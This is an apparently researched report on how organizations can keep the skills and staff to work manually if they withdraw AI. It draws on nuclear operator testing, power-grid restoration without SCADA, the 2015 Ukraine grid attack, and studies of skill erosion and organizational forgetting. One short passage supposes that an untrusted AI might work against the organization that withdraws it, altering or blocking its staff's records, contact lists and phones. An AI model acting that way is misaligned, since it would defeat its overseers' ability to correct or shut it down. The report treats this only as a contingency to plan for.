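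| Crews tested | One fails | Two fail | Three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25%: Green | 50%: White | 75%: White |
| 5 | 20%: no finding | 40%: Green | 60%: White |
| 6 | 17%: no finding | 33%: Green | 50%: White |

A plant receives a finding only if more than 20% of its crews fail, so one failure produces a Green finding at a plant with four crews but no finding at a plant with five.

Chance also affects whether a plant gets a finding. A plant with five crews gets one if two or more fail. If each crew has a 30% chance of failing, which would be a serious weakness, the plant would still avoid a finding in 53% of years. It would have about a 15% chance of avoiding one for three years in a row, assuming that the crews neither improve nor get worse. If each crew has only a 10% chance of failing, the plant still has an 8% chance of a finding in any year. A single year's crew results are therefore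 fairly weak evidence of how good the crews are, and the individual rate, which covers many more people, is a useful second measure.

### From the simulator to the real plant

The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2011) explains why the agency's staff rely on test results. Plants judge safety equipment partly through periodic tests, such as starting an emergency pump that may sit idle for most of its life. The staff argued that exams can serve the same purpose for operators, who rarely face a real emergency, and that operators' performance in the plant affects the risk of an accident.

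Unlike pumps, people can prepare for a test. Operators usually know roughly when they will be tested, and the NRC announces its inspections, which happen every two years. The results show what crews can do in a week when they expect trouble, but they might be less ready for a real fault during a quiet night.

The staff also made their inference conditional on the plant writing and running the exams properly, since a plant whose operators were getting worse could keep its pass rate up with easier questions. Inspectors therefore grade the exams as well as the operators. They rate the difficulty of written questions and individual tasks from 1 to 5, and count a 1 (too easy) or a 5 (too hard) as a flaw. The 20% and 40% thresholds are used here too, but they apply to the share of flawed questions, tasks or scenario events.

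Scores can also mislead when exam questions leak. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) describes a plant where several exam security problems affected most or all of the licensed operators. The NRC gave it a White finding, although there was no evidence that anyone would otherwise have failed. Another plant had reused too many questions, but its operators scored about the same on the reused parts as on exams without repeats. That finding stayed Green.

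The NRC bases the thresholds on expert judgment and considers that operating experience has borne them out, but the technical basis cites no statistics linking failure rates to real errors in the plant. It sets the White threshold at 40% by doubling 20%, so that only widespread problems lead to an extra inspection. The thresholds are best read as points at which someone should investigate. An insurer that used them for its claims teams would have no particular reason to think that 19% is safe and 21% is not.

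### When manual action counts as a safeguard

Even a capable crew needs enough time to act. The NRC addresses this most explicitly in its fire rules, which require at least one set of shutdown equipment to survive any fire. Where two redundant sets share a fire area, a plant can separate them with a three-hour fire barrier, a one-hour fire barrier, or more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it. The last two options also require fire detectors and automatic suppression.

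Many plants relied, or planned to rely, on people instead of the physical protection that the rules would otherwise require. If a fire closed a valve that had to stay open, an operator would walk to it and open it by hand. Crediting a manual action means accepting it as a substitute for that protection.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 report also known as NUREG-1852, gives the agency's staff criteria for judging such requests. It distinguishes actions that operators take as soon as they detect a fire from those that first require them to diagnose a fault. The calculation has three ingredients:

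- The available time runs from the cue, such as an alarm, to the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts.
- The diagnosis time is how long operators take to work out what is wrong and decide what to do.
- The implementation time covers fetching equipment, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked.

The time that people need to take over therefore has two parts, and the time margin becomes:

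time margin = available time ÷ (diagnosis time + implementation time)

Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses similar quantities but measures the whole window from the reactor's shutdown and lists the delay before the cue separately. It also uses a median response time, which half of crews would exceed, and this is one reason to want a margin well above 1.

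Suppose a fire starts at noon, an alarm at 12:10 shows that a valve has closed, and equipment will be damaged at 1:00 unless someone opens the valve. Operators have 50 minutes from the alarm. They need 8 minutes to diagnose the problem, 7 to collect a radio and reach the valve, 6 to open it and 4 to confirm that water is flowing, for a total of 25. The margin is the time available divided by the time needed, which is 2 in this case.

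Smoke then blocks the usual route, which adds 10 minutes, and putting on breathing equipment adds another 5. The operators now need 40 minutes, and the margin falls to 1.25. If the alarm also sounds 15 minutes late, they have only 35 minutes left and the margin falls below 0.9, so they would arrive too late even if every step went as planned.

In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of experts to estimate how much time such complications would add. Its criteria also cover communications, protective equipment and staffing. The agency wants plants to time people doing the actual job as far as possible, because an estimate made at a desk may miss obstacles such as a locked door.

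The NRC calls an action feasible if people can do it in the available time, and reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions. One successful demonstration is not enough, because it shows only that the action is feasible. If five crews took 22, 25, 31, 44 and 55 minutes to open the valve, the margin based on their average time would be a comfortable 1.4. But the slowest crew would miss the 50-minute deadline, and that crew might be on duty when the valve has to be opened.

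*Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* is one plant's 98-page evaluation of its own operator actions against the 2007 criteria. It includes photographs of the equipment that operators would have to handle, floor plans of the fire areas and an estimate of how soon the smoke detectors would respond. An organization with an AI scheduling system could similarly list every job its staff would have to take over, who would do it and where they would find the information, though few of those jobs would be physical tasks at a known location, such as turning a valve.

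The NRC (2005) had proposed a general rule with acceptance criteria for manual actions after a fire. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected that emergencies are hard to simulate and that the proposal didn't specify the conditions for training and demonstrations. It wanted the NRC to withhold approval until every operator at a plant had succeeded within a time set by the agency. That standard would be demanding, and a plant would have to meet it again whenever it hired an operator. But the objection about conditions is sound, because a crew that opens the valve in 25 minutes in clear air has shown little about how it would do in smoke.

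### Manual backup for digital protection systems

Nuclear plants also have protection systems that shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. These systems have several redundant channels so that one broken part can't disable the whole system. But if all the channels run the same software, one defect could disable them all at once.

NRC policy dating from 1993 requires plants to consider this kind of failure. It also calls for control-room displays and controls that are independent of the safety computers and let operators start critical safety functions by hand. A plant can count manual action as its backup if it shows that operators would have enough time and information. If there is too little time, the plant generally needs a second automatic system that is unlikely to share the defect. Bainbridge recommended a similar division of work between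 people and automatic systems.

Offices can easily overlook the requirement for independent displays and controls. If hospital staff can see the list of waiting patients only on the AI scheduler's own screens, they have no backup when the hospital switches it off, however good they are at scheduling.

### What an ordinary office lacks

Crew tests at nuclear plants work partly because engineers have spent decades listing what can go wrong. They know what happens when a pump stops and how many minutes the crew has to respond. An AI system that handles purchasing or insurance claims may fail in ways nobody has listed, and it may give no cue. If it starts approving slightly inflated invoices, no alarm sounds, and much of the time available to respond may be gone before someone notices. Even in the nuclear tests, crews face faults that somebody thought of beforehand, like the instrument failures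 that airlines rehearse.

Plants also have realistic simulators, which they check against data from the real plant, and they keep a record of the simulators' defects. But the NRC treats a simulator defect as a minor finding unless it contributed to operators' mistakes in a real event, so a flaw could persist for some time without much penalty. Most offices have no simulator. Giving an insurer's adjusters a stack of test claims would not reproduce angry customers calling back or a queue that grows while they work.

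Under the licensing system, an operator who fails a test can come off shift, and the plant then needs another licensed person to fill in. The NRC also applies its grading system to licensed staff who normally work elsewhere in the plant, because they could return to the control room fairly quickly. An insurer that has kept only four adjusters could hardly send two of them away for retraining. It might have former adjusters in other departments, but it can't know whether they could still help unless it tests them too.

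Even excellent simulator results show only part of a plant's manual capacity. They show whether a crew can bring a fault under control, but not whether the plant would have enough people for weeks of extra work.

An outside inspector is probably the hardest part to copy. A company that tests its own staff can choose the questions and the pass mark, and the manager who grades the answers may be the one who cut the training budget. Internal auditors, an insurer or a major customer could do some of the NRC's work, but they would need to see the tests and the first-attempt failures, and have some power to act on bad results.

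## How power grids prepare to run without their control systems

Nuclear crew tests show whether a few people in one control room can handle a fault. An organization that loses its AI may also need many more people than it normally has on duty, and a way for them to share information that computers used to exchange. Power companies have planned for this in some detail, because their operators depend on computers to monitor and control equipment that may be hundreds of miles away.

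### What the control systems do

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power stations to local distribution networks, which deliver it to customers. The lines meet at substations, where circuit breakers connect and disconnect them. Most substations have no permanent staff. Operators in a control room monitor them through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from each site and lets the operators open or close breakers remotely.

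The energy management system is the software that interprets readings from across the grid. Its state estimator calculates the current condition of the whole grid, and its contingency analysis predicts what would happen if, for example, a major line failed in the next minute. The system also helps match the output of power stations to demand.

Grid control systems are conventional computer systems rather than AI, but losing them is much like losing an AI that gathers information and acts on it. A utility working manually does without remote control and the software that depends on it, though its staff still have phones, PCs and spreadsheets.

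### Restarting a grid after a blackout

A blackout is hard to reverse because most power stations need electricity to start. Utilities therefore rely on a few "blackstart" plants that can start on their own. Restoration goes roughly as follows:

1. The control room agrees on a strategy with the reliability coordinator, which has the highest authority over the grid in its region, and tells a blackstart plant to start.
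2. Crews set the breakers to create a cranking path, a route that carries power from the blackstart plant to other power stations so that they can start too.
3. The control room reconnects customers in small blocks. Supply has to match demand closely, and one power station adjusts its output to hold the frequency steady.
4. This produces an island, a section of grid that runs on its own. Operators build several islands and join them when their voltages and frequencies line up.
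5. The utility reconnects to its neighbors and returns to normal automatic balancing.

None of the early steps strictly requires SCADA. Someone can go to a substation and close the breaker there, and power station staff can read and control the frequency from their own equipment. But without SCADA, control room operators can't see the result of each step, so they have to ask the people on site.

### Eight utilities and an imagined blackout

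In January 2016, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, published a review of nine organizations' restoration plans. They worked with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The plans were mostly thorough, but the reviewers wanted to know which steps would be difficult if SCADA or other data systems failed during a blackout. A cyberattack in Ukraine a month earlier had made that question more urgent.

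The follow-up study, which FERC published in 2017, covered eight utilities that volunteered. The study team chose utilities from different regions that had large responsibilities, that it considered competent, and that had been through events such as hurricanes or earlier blackouts. The team read their plans and procedures, discussed them with staff and visited all eight utilities.

The team assumed that a blackout and the loss of control systems had happened together, and considered several scenarios. In the mildest, some substations stopped sending data. In a worse one, restoration began so late that backup batteries ran out and substations across the grid stopped sending data. In others, utilities lost SCADA or the energy management system entirely, lost the data link between control centers, or lost the controls of a power station needed for the restart. Losing the data link mattered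 least, because control rooms don't use it to carry out restoration steps. If a power station lost its controls, the utilities would use another plant or start from a different island.

All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or the energy management system, and the study team agreed. They expected the work to take longer and need more people. Most had trained their operators to handle losing SCADA during normal operation but had not included that loss in their restoration drills.

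The team based its conclusion on documents, discussions and site visits, without turning off a control system and timing the crews. Pilots tend to overrate their manual flying skills, and utilities may likewise overrate their plans. The eight utilities had also volunteered and were selected through a process that favored experience and competence, so a typical utility might be less ready.

### Crews at the substations

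Without SCADA, people on site have to do every job it did remotely. Crews switch breakers on instructions from the control room. They also report voltages, look for damage and monitor the backup battery. The utilities told FERC that they wouldn't need people at every substation, or at any one substation for the whole restoration. Some had already decided where to send crews first, such as substations next to large power stations or on the links to neighboring grids. One had chosen certain substations as bases with crews around the clock and planned inspection routes from each base to the others. Crews would visit minor sites only for a particular reason.

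Once the switching at a substation is finished, some utilities send someone else to monitor it so that people with switching skills can move on. The replacements may be workers who normally maintain or build power lines. After an exercise, one utility decided to give them regular refresher training in this unfamiliar work. All eight utilities use specially trained staff to join islands, the parts of the grid that are running separately.

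Crews might have trouble getting to work, since a wide blackout could clog the roads with traffic, so one utility had arranged for helicopters. Some utilities kept lists assigning particular people to particular substations. Others found that vacations and illness soon made such lists wrong, so they preferred to have several people qualified for each job.

Most utilities planned for 12-hour shifts, or at most 16 hours in an emergency. A substation may have a cot or two, but it generally doesn't have enough food, water or toilets for a long stay. The utilities reused the food and hotel arrangements from their storm plans, though in a blackout the hotels might have no power either.

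Utilities would also bring more people into the control room: extra operators, scribes to keep the log, liaisons to update the reliability coordinator, and "pinners" to mark the state of lines and breakers on a paper diagram. One utility had created the post of "communicator" to organize readings from the field before operators see them. Most of these people would handle information so that the operators can concentrate on decisions about the grid.

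### Phones, batteries and fuel

Without SCADA, most of this information arrives by voice. But a communications failure can disable both SCADA and a utility's usual phones. All eight had satellite or other wireless systems as a backup. They worried that mobile networks would be overloaded, satellite capacity would run short, and the delay on satellite calls would make conversation harder. They preferred to own their backup equipment where possible, so they wouldn't depend on someone else to repair it during a crisis.

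Much of this work has to be done before backup power runs out. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight utilities thought that full restoration after a widespread blackout could take more than a day, even with SCADA. If a substation has eight hours of battery power and its crew needs six hours to get there and take over, the time margin (battery time divided by crew time) is about 1.3. If traffic doubles the crew's time, the margin falls to 0.67 and the battery runs out before the crew can take over.

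Crews can make a battery last longer by switching off anything inessential, and some utilities have installed generators at the most important substations. Generator fuel deteriorates in storage, so several utilities check or replace it regularly. Some also have priority contracts with fuel suppliers. One utility warned that such a contract may be useless if the supplier's pumps have no power, or if the delivery trucks are stuck behind an electric garage door.

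### Paper records and offline calculations

All eight utilities would track the restoration by marking up paper diagrams of the grid. Some also had wall maps with colored magnets, or forms for crews to fill in at the substation. Substation meters generally show amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators at one utility had conversion tables on hand.

Engineers do many of the harder calculations in advance by simulating the restoration plan step by step and checking that voltages stay within limits. During a real blackout, operators at several utilities would compare field readings with the simulation. If they had to depart from the plan, some utilities could enter the new readings into an offline model and test the next step before anyone operated a breaker.

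Most also had a spreadsheet to calculate each island's spare generating capacity, and so how many customers they could safely reconnect next. FERC suggested keeping a laminated copy in case the computers were down. This preparation is probably the most useful thing for an AI-run organization to copy. Staff who take over from an AI scheduling system will do better if they already have a basic schedule to adjust.

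### Why the later stages are harder

In the first few hours of a restoration, operators work with small islands and follow a plan that engineers have already checked. The state estimator and contingency analysis would not help then, even if they worked, because they analyze a grid that already has power.

The state estimator and contingency analysis become important as islands join up and the utility reconnects with its neighbors, because there are then many more readings to collect and a failure in one place can affect a much larger area. But both need data from SCADA. Engineers can try to replace them with an offline model, although the study team thought that setting it up by hand might become less feasible at this stage. One utility hoped to build a model that it could update every several hours. That might be good enough for a quiet grid, but a line can fail between updates.

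Several utilities also had detectors at major substations that send measurements through a separate system. One utility was developing a way to estimate the state of the grid from these measurements, which would give operators a partial view without SCADA. Operators could also leave the islands separate for longer. Customers would have power, and a new failure would be less likely to spread across the region. This would be especially sensible after a cyberattack, when nobody could be sure the original problem was gone.

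An insurer's hardest work might also come later. After a month without AI, its adjusters would have to reconcile thousands of payments, spot duplicate claims and estimate how much money to hold in reserve. They might find that only the AI had ever done those jobs.

### What drills revealed

By 2016, a few of the eight utilities had practiced restarting the grid without SCADA. They told FERC that teamwork was critical because more people were involved, and that staff who had been through real outages organized the response better. They also found that crews needed security escorts at some sites and that people in unfamiliar roles needed periodic training. Staff who practiced with the forms for recording meter readings found ways to improve them. One utility was making videos of individual substations for people who didn't normally work there.

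A blackstart can also change who directs the crews. Local distribution control centers usually direct distribution crews in an ordinary storm, but transmission operators take charge of them during a blackstart. One utility especially emphasized this in its drills because a crew that waits for instructions from its usual control center could delay everyone else.

Utilities can run these drills without risking a real blackout. Operators normally train on a simulator that reproduces their SCADA screens. The study team suggested disabling the simulator's remote control and monitoring. Operators would then give instructions by voice, and support staff would enter each switching step to see whether it would have worked.

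The reliability standards in force at the time of FERC's 2016 review required utilities to verify their restoration plans every five years and to have backup arrangements in case a control center stopped working. Some utilities went further and temporarily moved their operations to the backup site. The reviewers approved, because a real move can expose unknown problems.

But a backup control center usually has computers similar to the main center's. Working there shows that the utility could manage after a fire at the main center, but it doesn't show that staff could manage without the software. A second AI supplier would be the same kind of backup for an AI-run organization.

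### The 2015 attack in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that control-room staff watched their cursors move across the screen as the attackers shut down substations, and that they couldn't log back in because the attackers had changed the passwords.

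The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They disabled the devices that connected the control rooms to the breakers, wiped computers and interfered with backup power supplies. They flooded phone lines with calls so that customers couldn't report outages.

The Ukrainian power companies took their SCADA control systems offline and sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis by the cybersecurity training organization SANS. This is much better evidence that people can run a grid manually than a plan or an interview, because crews restored the power while someone was trying to stop them.

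The task was easier than the one in the American study, though. The attack hit local distribution, so crews could reconnect customers to a transmission grid that was still running and didn't have to build islands from nothing. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low. The weather was also unusually warm, and many Ukrainians were used to power cuts. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

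Returning to normal operation took the companies much longer than restoring power. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that all three were still working under constraints when US officials interviewed them. More than two months after the attack, they were still operating the substations by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Sobczak and Behr reported that the hardest-hit companies couldn't trust their networks enough to return to normal. A company that had planned for only one night of disruption would have found this difficult.

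American planners may have paid too little attention to outages of that length. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* says it is unclear how much the United States has prepared to run a damaged grid for a long time while losing more equipment, as Ukraine has had to do during the war. The report also notes that exercises often treat an emergency as a single, unusual event.

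Real cyberattacks haven't tested the American plans in this way. Ball (2025), the head of the E-ISAC, the electricity industry's center for sharing threat information, told Congress that as of December 2025 no loss of power supply in North America could be attributed to a cyberattack. The danger may be growing, however. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports a warning from the acting undersecretary of energy, Alexander Fitzsimmons, that the grid's expansion to meet demand from AI is giving attackers more targets.

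CISA's alert advised organizations to practice operating or shutting down safely on the assumption that their control system is actively working against them. Organizations that withdraw an AI because they no longer trust it should probably assume the same about the AI. Their staff would need contact lists, records and phones that the AI couldn't alter or block.

Utilities have one advantage over many AI-run organizations. A grid that loses SCADA normally keeps delivering power, because the breakers stay as they are. The SANS analysis mentions many such failures that caused no outage. But if an insurer switches off the AI that settles its claims, claims processing stops at once.

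### Counting people and messages

The utilities' plans suggest that any organization could estimate, before it has to work manually, how many qualified people the work would need and how many messages they would have to exchange.

Suppose a utility needs one person at each of 40 substations, day and night. With 12-hour shifts, it needs 80 people a day, or 100 on its list if a fifth are sick, away or stuck in traffic. Over a longer period, people also need days off. Staffing 40 substations for all 168 hours of a week takes 6,720 hours of work. If each person can work five 12-hour shifts a week, the utility needs 112 people, even if nobody is ever absent. Eighty people could cover all 40 substations for the first day, but only 28 substations week after week.

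The number of messages matters just as much. If each substation phones in its readings every 15 minutes and a call takes two minutes, the control room receives 160 calls an hour. That is 320 minutes of conversation, so at least six people have to do nothing but answer the phone, before anyone gives a switching instruction. In general:

people needed for messages = messages per hour × minutes per message ÷ 60

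With only three people on the phones, the control room could take at most 90 of the 160 calls, or 56%. Sending more crews to substations wouldn't help, because the control room couldn't take their calls. An organization's manual capacity is thus limited by whichever resource it runs out of first.

The same calculation applies to an office. If an AI purchasing system exchanges 3,000 messages a day with suppliers and a person needs four minutes for each, the messages alone would take 200 hours a day, enough work for 25 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with five purchasing staff might fall behind on the first morning even if all five passed every test of individual skill.

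Organizations can fairly easily count an AI system's messages from its logs, and repeat the count each year to see if the manual workload is growing. The count may overstate that workload, since people would combine several questions in one call and skip others. It may also understate it if staff have to phone each other about things the AI tracked internally. A timed drill in which staff count their calls would give a better figure, especially if it lasts beyond the first shift.

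## How organizations lose knowledge when staff and records go

Power companies can count the crews and phone calls they would need because they know which jobs the crews would have to do. An organization that has automated its office work may not know which jobs its staff would have to take over. At one accounting firm in Northern Europe, software had carried out a step in clients' tax accounts for years. When the firm withdrew the software, nobody did the step, because the remaining accountants didn't know it existed.

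### An accounting firm withdraws its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the pseudonyms AccComp for the firm and FAMSyst for the software. AccComp had almost 1,000 employees, and the unit in the study kept the books for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment.

The software did fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings, machines and cars. Accountants write off part of an asset's cost each year as depreciation, but the amount in a company's accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return. For a €100,000 machine, the accounts might show €10,000 of depreciation in the first year and the tax return €25,000. Someone has to record the €15,000 difference and keep adjusting it in later years. Otherwise, errors build up and become hard to trace. The tax rules gave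 little practical guidance, so accountants learned this mainly by doing it.

AccComp adopted FAMSyst in 2008. It was conventional rule-based software rather than a modern AI system, but it did nearly the whole job. Accountants entered the assets and the depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the amounts, allocated the differences and produced a report that looked like the tax form. It also supplied answers to tax officials' likely questions, and its maker updated it whenever the law changed. Errors, which had been frequent, became rare, so the accountants had good reason to trust it.

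The firm took some precautions. It made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and passed the lessons on to colleagues. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend and never assessed their skills. One accountant recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already handled the new rules. FAMSyst could explain its calculations at the press of a key, but the accountants rarely used this feature. They stopped checking the reports, for which they were legally responsible, and at least one pasted the software's answers straight into replies to the tax agency.

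In 2015, managers replaced FAMSyst and the firm's main accounting system with a single standard platform that had no fixed-asset functions, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise with them.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, explains how the gap went unnoticed. The accountants had told managers what they wanted from the new platform, but couldn't ask for functions they didn't know the old software performed. One of these functions allocated the depreciation differences. One accountant said people had talked about leaving out some "luxury feature" without realizing it was this function.

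Nobody allocated the differences for two years. Clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who reconstructed the missing amounts in Excel and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

### Why nobody stopped the decline

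Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as loops of cause and effect. They draw four loops:

- In the mindfulness loop, difficult work makes people pay attention to it. They slowly get better at it, and the work becomes easier.
- In the reliance loop, people hand the difficult work to software, and it becomes easier immediately.
- In the individual skill-erosion loop, people who rely on the software become complacent. They pay less attention and lose skill, which makes the work harder for them and gives them more reason to rely on the software.
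- In the organizational skill-erosion loop, the software improves the firm's results, so managers see little reason to enforce training. Staff then pay even less attention.

The software's reliability made all this worse, because accountants who never found an error could reasonably stop checking. The explanation feature could have helped people keep up their knowledge, but they didn't look things up, perhaps because it reassured them that they could if they ever needed to.

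The loops are a plausible reconstruction, but nobody measured how strong they were. Practicing accountants who reviewed the model found it relevant to their own work. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test of the model.

Skill is hard to measure directly, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues propose looking at whether staff understand the steps the system performs, keep up with the rules of their field and examine the results. A manager at AccComp could have counted how often accountants opened the explanation feature or corrected a report. A count of zero for either would have been a good reason to test the accountants' skills, though it would not have proved that those skills were fading.

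### Relearning the work

The accountants could still open old client files in an offline version of FAMSyst. They compared the figures in them with their own calculations and copied the finished tax forms into Excel to work out the program's logic. This helped with the simpler cases. They also read the software's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and worked through example cases together. AccComp sent them to Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now mandatory. They wrote manuals as they went.

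By the middle of 2017 their skills were clearly improving, so rebuilding even this one specialty probably took about two years. AccComp also had advantages that an organization withdrawing AI might lack. It chose when to withdraw the software, could still consult the old system, and had access to the maker's consultants. An organization that no longer trusts its AI supplier would not want to hire it to explain what went wrong.

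The firm later looked again for ways to automate the repetitive parts of the job, but its managers now wanted the teams themselves to have the expertise. The accounting manager, though deeply frustrated by the withdrawal, thought that having to understand the work again might be good for the firm.

### How far one case can be trusted

The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers were studying automation in general and discovered the loss of skills by accident. That was fortunate, because a firm that knew it had this problem might not have let them study it.

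But they began interviewing in November 2016, after the withdrawal, and had no earlier measurements of anyone's skill. They relied on people's memories of the previous decade, and only four of the employees had lost skill themselves. According to the 2018 paper, one accountant had never done fixed-asset accounting before FAMSyst arrived, so she had no old skill to lose. AccComp used the software for over a decade according to the earlier paper, but for seven years according to the later one.

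The case also has no comparison firm. If the key user had stayed, or if AccComp had trained a second one, someone might have noticed the missing step within weeks. The case shows how this kind of loss can happen, but not how often it happens or how much each cause contributed.

### Measuring how fast an organization forgets

Economists have tried to measure organizational forgetting with production records. They start from the learning curve: factories usually need less labor per unit as they gain experience. The traditional measure of experience is total output to date, which can only rise. A model with forgetting replaces it with a stock of knowledge that can also shrink:

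K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t, q(t) is the output that month, and λ is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing and K is its total output to date. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best predicts productivity.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production disappears rapidly, and that total output greatly overstates how much of it remains. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on this research, reports their estimate as a loss of 15% to 25% a month. It gives a range of 3% to 6% for later work by the economist Peter Thompson.

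In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to original records in the US National Archives to account for changes in what the shipyards were building. These changes matter because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will slow down even if it has forgotten nothing. He found far less forgetting than earlier studies had, and wrote that the true rate "may well be zero."

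The differences between these estimates become very large within a year:

| Monthly loss | Knowledge left after a year without production | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| 15% | 14% | 4.3 months |
| 6% | 48% | 11 months |
| 3% | 69% | 23 months |
| 0% | 100% | never |

Most organizations that adopt AI keep producing, but the work people do can collapse while total output grows, so q should count only people's work. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* raises a similar worry about recessions, when factories slow down and might lose some of their knowledge.

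Suppose an insurer's staff have settled 1,000 claims a month for many years, and AI then takes over 900 of them. At a monthly loss of 5%, the staff's stock of knowledge falls to 59% of its old level after a year. At 20%, it falls to 16%. Work slows less than proportionally, because on a typical learning curve each doubling of the stock cuts the time per unit by about 20%. The staff would need about 19% more time per claim in the first case and 80% more in the second. The insurer could probably cover the 19% with overtime.

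These figures shouldn't be used to forecast anything for a real office. The shipyard estimates range from almost total loss in a year to no loss, and shipyard work is very different from the work of a claims department. The model also treats knowledge as one quantity that shrinks smoothly. AccComp's accountants left out a step without noticing, rather than doing every step a little more slowly, and no productivity figure would have revealed the omission.

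It also matters whether knowledge leaves with people or fades among those who stay. Argote and colleagues found that hiring and firing had no significant effect at the shipyards. But *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* separates turnover from individual skill decay at ambulance companies, and finds that turnover had about twice the effect. If that holds elsewhere, keeping experienced people would do more for an organization's manual capacity than giving refresher courses to those who remain. That seems right at AccComp, where one resignation removed much of the expertise.

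### Why written instructions may not be enough

Writing everything down before people leave helps, but skilled people can't always say what they know. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes this argument about one of the most heavily documented technologies in the world. The American weapons designers interviewed for the paper said their work depended heavily on judgment that newcomers acquired by working alongside experienced designers. Equations and computer programs weren't enough to produce a working weapon, so designers also relied on experience.

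MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy existing bombs. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own version until 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, but did not test a bomb until 1952. One might expect copying to be much faster than inventing if documents contained everything that mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, a later generation would have to partly reinvent them.

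The delays are weaker evidence than they appear, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. Reinvention is also easier than invention when people know the thing works. The interviews with designers are more convincing than the delays.

In the 2000s, the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads, for the first time since the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the warhead program by about a year and cost almost $70 million.

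Missing records were only part of the problem. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the new plant followed what people knew of the old process and still made a faulty product. The process depended on an impurity in the original raw material, and a modern cleaning step removed that impurity. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out. Engineers found the cause only by making the material and investigating why it failed.

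### The truck factor

Software teams have an unusually good record of who wrote what, because their version control systems log every change. Researchers use these logs to estimate a project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) to put the project in serious trouble.

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) sets out a widely used method that scores each developer's authorship of each file. Creating the file counts most, later changes by the same developer raise the score, and changes by other people lower it. The algorithm then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, counts the files that have no expert left, and repeats until more than half the files have none. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

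Say a project has ten files. Ana is the only expert on four, Ben on three and Chloe on two, and Ana and Ben share the last one. Removing Ana leaves four files without an expert. Removing Ben as well leaves eight, so the truck factor is 2. But if AI wrote Ben's three files and he never understood them, Ana's departure alone leaves seven files that nobody understands, and the real truck factor is 1.

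An open source project can recover from losing its truck-factor developers, the few people whose departure would stall it. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all of theirs. New developers took over 128 of those projects, or 41%. They learned the code from what the old developers had left behind. An organization that withdrew AI would ask roughly the same of its staff.

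Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, asked what happens to the truck factor when AI writes part of the code. They compared the code developers added to 2,094 files with the ChatGPT conversations linked in those files, and found that on average 39% of the added code was an exact copy. They then took 24 well-known projects and, in 10% to 50% of each developer's files, subtracted 39% of the lines the developer had added.

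In the simulation, 87 of the 120 truck factors changed, and 86 of those fell, typically by two developers. With half the files affected, the truck factor fell from 18 to 16 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code and from 604 to 564 for Linux. These drops are small, but the simulation removed only about a fifth of each developer's lines, and some AI companies now report that AI writes a far higher share of their code.

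The method may also be too forgiving. Cury and Avelino use this score for a developer's expertise on a file, where ln is the natural logarithm:

score = 5.282 + 0.232 × ln(1 + lines added) + 0.362 (if the developer created the file) − 0.288 × ln(lines in the file) − 0.194 × ln(1 + days since the developer's last change)

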